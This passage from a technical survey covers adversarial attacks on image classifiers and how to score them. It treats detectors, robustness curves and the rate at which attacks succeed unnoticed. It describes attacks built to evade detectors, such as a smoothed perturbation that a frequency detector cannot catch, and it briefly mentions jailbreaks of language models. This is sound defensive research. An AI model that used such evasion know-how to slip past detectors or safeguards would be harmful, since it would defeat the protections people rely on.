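Learning those probabilities from examples requires far too much data. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that the error of a standard density estimate shrinks with the number of examples N as N^(−4/(4+d)), where d is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many examples in one dimension and 38 times as many in 17 dimensions, the largest number in their simulations. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 dimensions, the factor is 2^769, a number with more than 230 digits. Natural images have a lot of structure that a better method could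 use, but no such method comes with a guarantee.

KL is also difficult to estimate for an attack because it requires the logarithm of an average. The probability of a sequence of observations under attack is an average over all the hidden states that could have produced it. Averaging the logarithms instead is easier, but gives only an upper limit on the relevant term.

In the four larger simulations, Franzmeyer and colleagues used an even simpler substitute. They penalised the squared distance between each observation shown to the agent and the one that physics would predict from the previous step. This penalty makes sequences look plausible, but it does not measure KL, so the results do not show that these attacks stayed within a known limit on divergence. They controlled KL exactly only in the one-step example.

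### Detection and classification

KL divergence measures how detectable a particular attack is, but a defender usually wants protection against every perturbation within some distance, including ones nobody has tried. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector offering this protection would be nearly as hard to build as a robust classifier.

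In his definition, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust for an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly without rejecting it, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and use the label of that input.

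Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. By the triangle inequality, any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector never accepts a misclassified input that close to x, so the classifier must label the input it finds correctly. The argument resembles the result that a code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

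The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives any other input within ε/2 a different label. This construction requires that a point exist halfway between any two images, which is true for the usual norms. It also reduces accuracy on untouched images, since the detector rejects those for which the original classifier was not robust.

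Neither construction is practical, because searching every input within ε/2 of an image is intractable for a neural network. A skeptic could therefore say that the theorem allows detection to be easy while practical classification remains hard. Tramèr replies that the constructed classifier needs no additional training data, and that the evidence so far suggests robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than a lack of computing power. This argument is reasonable, but it isn't part of the proof.

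He used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each, he assumed the reported error rates held against every attack, and compared the implied classifier with the best real one at half the distance. One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, implied 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, where the best classifier of the time reached 30%. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art, though none of the papers had claimed such an advance. Many detectors have since failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked.

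Detectors with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, one had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at an L∞ distance of 8/255, close to the 39% that the best comparable classifier had at half that distance. The detector by Zhang and colleagues is also consistent with the theorem. At an L2 budget of 0.5, it rejects 93% of ordinary images. Each of those rejections counts as an error, so the detector is robust for at most 7% of ordinary images, which is too few to imply a surprisingly robust classifier.

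The theorem covers any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including all Lp norms with p ≥ 1 and LPIPS without its learned weights. It does not cover patch attacks, which are usually measured by the size of the altered area. It also does not apply when the distance is the probability that a person notices a change, because two changes that viewers almost never notice can add up to one that they usually notice.

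## Scoring robustness with a detection curve

An attack may do little harm if somebody notices it in time, so a benchmark could count only the attacks that both fool the model and escape notice. The benchmark would need two curves, showing how the chance of detection and the share of attacks that fool the model change with perturbation strength. Researchers already plot the second, called a robustness curve.

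### Accuracy at every budget

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed reporting a classifier's error at every perturbation budget ε instead of just one. The curve shows the share of inputs that have at least one misclassified image within distance ε. Later work usually plots accuracy instead, so the curve starts at the model's accuracy on unperturbed images and falls as ε grows.

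To draw the curve, researchers look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. Some attacks search for this perturbation directly. For attacks that work within a fixed budget ε, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a binary search over ε. Suppose the smallest perturbations for five images have sizes 0, 1.5, 3, 6 and 12, where 0 means that the model gets the unperturbed image wrong. Robust accuracy is then 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 2, 40% at 4 and 20% at 8.

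Testing at a few well-chosen budgets can't replace the curve. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two separate sets of budgets, one classifier can be more robust at every budget in the first set while another is more robust at every budget in the second. Of the 22 robustness papers they checked from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at only one budget. Testing at one budget also encourages overfitting, because a training method can score well by moving the model's mistakes just beyond the tested distance. On two datasets, their curves changed slope at about the budget used in training, which may be a sign of such overfitting.

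In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a benchmark built on whole curves. They run several minimum-norm attacks on each image and keep the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. The attacks can miss a smaller one, so the measured curve may be too high. Further searching can only lower it, so testing of a new model can stop early if its curve after 4,000 passes through the network already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000.

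An index ranks defences without requiring a choice of ε. It divides the area under each model's curve by the area under a "defence frontier", which uses the largest distance that any tested model achieved on each image. The area under a curve equals the average of the smallest distances, 4.5 in the five-image example, so the index compares average distances. Increasing a distance from 20 to 22 therefore raises the index as much as increasing it from 1 to 3, even if people notice almost every change of size 20.

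The index also depends on the norm. Among 20 CIFAR-10 defences, the one that ranked first under L∞ ranked 16th under L2, and the one that ranked first under L1 ranked 16th under L∞. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer had already warned that no norm matches human perception.

### Counting only unnoticed successes

Let S(ε) be the share of attacks that fool the model at strength ε, and D(ε) the share that an observer detects. If success and detection are independent, the share of attacks that succeed unnoticed is

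U(ε) = S(ε) × (1 − D(ε))

The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 5% | 15% | 45% | 85% |
| Attacks that fool model A | 10% | 20% | 45% | 90% |
| Attacks that fool model B | 5% | 15% | 55% | 99% |
| Undetected success against A | 9.5% | 17.0% | 24.8% | 13.5% |
| Undetected success against B | 4.8% | 12.8% | 30.3% | 14.9% |

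A benchmark with a budget of 4 would rank model B above model A. But an attacker who can choose the strength would choose 8, where about 30% of attacks on B succeed unnoticed, compared with 25% on A. A benchmark with a budget of 8 would also rank A higher, because the detection rate at a given strength is the same for both models. The detection curve adds a reason to compare them at 8 rather than 4 or 16.

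A better-informed attacker would use the weakest perturbation that works on each image. Against A, 10% of images need a strength of 2, another 10% need 4, another 25% need 8 and another 45% need 16. Multiplying each share by the chance that its perturbation goes undetected and adding the results gives 38.5%. The same calculation for B gives 41.9%. In general, the score is the average of 1 − D(d) over all images, where d is an image's smallest successful perturbation and images on which no attack succeeds count as zero. The score therefore requires both the detection curve D and these smallest distances, which Scionis and colleagues collect.

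In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) calculated undetected success for a detector that examines an image's frequency spectrum. Their results on CIFAR-10 are below.

| L∞ budget (levels) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 12.3% | 49.6% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Altered images the detector misses | 46.7% | 22.7% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
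| Undetected success | 5.8% | 11.3% | 4.9% | 0.3% | 0% |

Undetected success was highest at a budget of one level, an eighth of the usual benchmark budget. However, the attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and the false-alarm rate varied between columns. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and untouched images, the reported F1 scores imply false-alarm rates of about 41% at one level and 4% at eight. If false alarms were held at 5%, and assuming bell curves of equal width, undetected success would be roughly 37% at one level and 27% at two. The peak would still be at one level, but more than three times as high.

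A detector that flags everything would reduce undetected success to zero, so that measure means little without a fixed false-alarm rate. *A Few Large Shifts* sets its cut-off from untouched images alone. With n such images and a target rate α, the cut-off is the detector score ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, which is the 950th for 999 images and a 5% target. *FADER* (2020) plots the rejection rate beneath the accuracy curve, counting a rejected attack as a correct answer. Accuracy minus the rejection rate is the share of altered images that the model still labels correctly, so readers can distinguish a robust model from one that only rejects many inputs.

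### When success and detection are linked

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose half of the images are smooth and half are textured, and model A's 45% success rate and the 45% detection rate at ε = 8 are averages over the two halves.

| | Smooth: fooled, detected | Textured: fooled, detected | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks work best where people notice them | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% | 12.5% |
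| No link | 45%, 45% | 45%, 45% | 24.8% |
| Attacks work best where people miss them | 10%, 80% | 80%, 10% | 37% |

The averages alone are consistent with an undetected success rate anywhere from 0% to 45%. In general, this rate is at least S − D (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of S and 1 − D.

The formula that always holds is

U(ε) = S(ε) × (1 − D(ε | success))

where the last term is the detection rate among successful attacks only. An experimenter can measure it by showing viewers only attacks that worked, mixed with untouched images. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) avoids the problem by counting directly. Its "undetected rate" is the share of adversarial examples that fool the classifier and also get past the detector.

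### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has a 30% chance of detection, ten independent attempts all pass unnoticed with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But attempts are often not independent. Suppose 30% of reviewers always spot the noise and the other 70% never do. If one reviewer sees all ten images, the attacker escapes detection 70% of the time.

The right score also depends on what happens after an attack fails. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban a user the first time it catches a prohibited upload. Suppose an attacker keeps trying new images until one succeeds unnoticed or the site detects an attempt. The attacker's chance of success is U/(U + D), which gives the following results for the invented models.

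| | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 66% | 53% | 35% | 14% |
| Model B | 49% | 46% | 40% | 15% |

A patient attacker, who can fail without being detected, does best with the weakest perturbation, and B is the safer model against them. On the same two curves, A is safer against an attacker with a single attempt. An analyst therefore has to decide which attacker matters before calculating the score.

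### How uncertainty carries through

Errors in either curve affect the score. If the two estimates are independent, the variance of U is approximately

(1 − D)² × Var(S) + S² × Var(D)

Suppose the success rates at ε = 8 each come from 1,000 images and the detection rate from 100 independent judgements. The 95% interval for undetected success is then about 20% to 29% for A and 25% to 36% for B. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human judgements.

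The overlapping intervals don't mean the models are tied, because both scores use the same detection rate and an error in it moves them in the same direction. The difference between the scores is (0.55 − 0.45) × (1 − D), or 5.5 percentage points, with an interval of about 3 to 8. Taking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the worst case. A fuller analysis would resample both images and viewers, refit the detection curve each time, and record how the worst case varies.

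Changing the observer can matter more than sampling error. If detection at ε = 8 rose above about 69% and the other rates stayed the same, B would have the lower worst case. Published hit rates at that budget include over 80% in the bird survey by Redgrave and Czajka, which would favour B, and 27.4% in the study of M-Attack-V2, which would favour A.

### The case for norm bounds

Anyone with the original and perturbed images can calculate the norm of their difference almost instantly and get the same answer. A human study takes time and money, and another group of raters would give somewhat different results. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), norms and similar measures make limits on attackers easy to enforce and studies easy to compare.

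Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safeguards, have no such limit, because almost any text could be one. Researchers therefore have no agreed set of valid attacks, and no counterpart to accuracy at 8/255 for comparing defences. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Position*, and consider even the simpler problem of robustness within a norm bound largely unsolved.

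Norms also make it possible to prove that a model is robust. Suppose a model's score for the correct label exceeds every other score by 3, and moving the image by one unit of L2 distance provably changes that gap by at most 2. Then no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can change the label. Such a proof is called a certificate. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) applies certificates to a whole dataset. If images with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, and no change within ε alters a true label, then the share of images that a model both labels correctly and certifies is a lower limit on its accuracy under any attack within ε, including attacks not yet invented.

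Exact verification of a neural network is NP-complete, and Mangal and colleagues report that leading methods could need up to five minutes per image on a small network and still fail to finish on a fifth of the images. They recommend training networks so that faster, less exact methods can certify them. They also argue that nobody can specify general visual similarity precisely enough for a proof. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, much as attacks on LPIPS exploit its errors.

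A certificate does not limit undetected success, because people notice some changes of a given norm far more often than others. If no perturbation smaller than 1.5 works, every successful attack must be at least that large. But even if people notice most changes of that size, an attacker could choose one that is hard to see.

The strongest argument for a norm bound is that it tests a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a model that fails on small changes will also fail against that attacker. Carlini and colleagues call this implication almost certain, and Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small Lp perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

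The requirement applies whether or not a person looks at the images. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that a system checking millions of faces would lose its purpose if a person had to inspect each one. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easily noticed to count as truly successful attacks. That is reasonable where a human operator sees the images, but in Borji's example it would leave real failures uncounted. Borji also wants models to withstand visible changes such as blur and rotation, so he isn't arguing that small bounds are enough.

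The minimum-requirement argument also has limits. It applies only to attackers who can adjust every pixel, which someone putting a sticker on a road sign cannot do. And even a necessary property may not be worth training for if that training makes the model worse on ordinary images.

### Attackers with no need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues asked what real attackers have to achieve, and sorted them by how much freedom they have.

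| What the altered input must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | No compelling case found |
| Keep the original's content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Avoid looking or sounding suspicious | An advertisement that secretly commands a voice assistant |
| Carry some chosen content | Spam |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone |

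People watching a pirated boxing match will accept a cropped picture. Someone who wants to make self-driving cars miss a stop sign can knock it over without knowing any machine learning, and car makers have to prepare for missing signs anyway.

An attacker may not need a perturbation. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake. The average defended model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L∞ track misclassifies about one unmodified image in eight. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary inputs make this attack easier.

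They also tested the leading L∞ defence for MNIST digits against attackers who only had to keep the digit readable. Changing the background pixels fooled the defence on every image. Drawing a random line across the digit also worked well, taking a median of six tries to find a mistake.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought the test set attack gives too much weight to how many errors a model makes and too little to how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He would weight ordinary and adversarial errors by how often an attacker is present:

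expected error = (1 − q) × ordinary error + q × error under attack

In the example he gives, one defended model is worth using only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

This critique counts more against a strict invisibility requirement than against a detection curve. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it, and a curve can represent these partial benefits. But if the attacker gains nothing from hiding, D should be zero. The score is then the plain success rate, and the attacker needs a different constraint, such as keeping the content recognisable.

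Defenders of norm bounds can rightly say that failing on small changes is a bad sign against any of these attackers, but the MNIST results show that passing is weak evidence of safety. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which norm-based training also helped against other kinds of change. But L∞ training did poorly in tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, so the benefit is unreliable.

### One observer, and attackers who adapt

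A detection curve applies to a particular observer and setting, so people and an automated detector need separate curves. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared four attacks with the same L∞ budget of about 25 levels, using a survey of 127 people and a detector based on frequency patterns. The SimBA-DCT attack did well at escaping human notice, but the detector caught 47% of its images without a false alarm. The detector caught only 26% of the images from a related attack, SimBA, but people noticed those more easily.

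Their own attack, ECLIPSE, smooths the perturbation, and the detector did no better than chance against it. An attack's success rate also depends on the setting. After JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads, the share of images that kept nearly all of their effect on the classifier ranged from 1% to 19%, depending on the attack.

ECLIPSE also shows why a measured detection rate can go out of date. If a new attack fooled models A and B as often as before at ε = 16 but lowered detection there from 85% to 40%, the worst undetected success would rise from 25% to 54% against A and from 30% to 59% against B, with no change in either model's robustness curve. A cautious score would use the lowest detection rate of any known attack at each strength, including attacks designed to evade the observer.

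Robust accuracy also goes out of date when someone finds a stronger attack. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported. Only a proof avoids this problem, and the available proofs cover norm-bounded perturbations. Researchers who publish robustness curves could at least release the altered images behind them, so that others can remeasure detection with new observers without rerunning the attacks.
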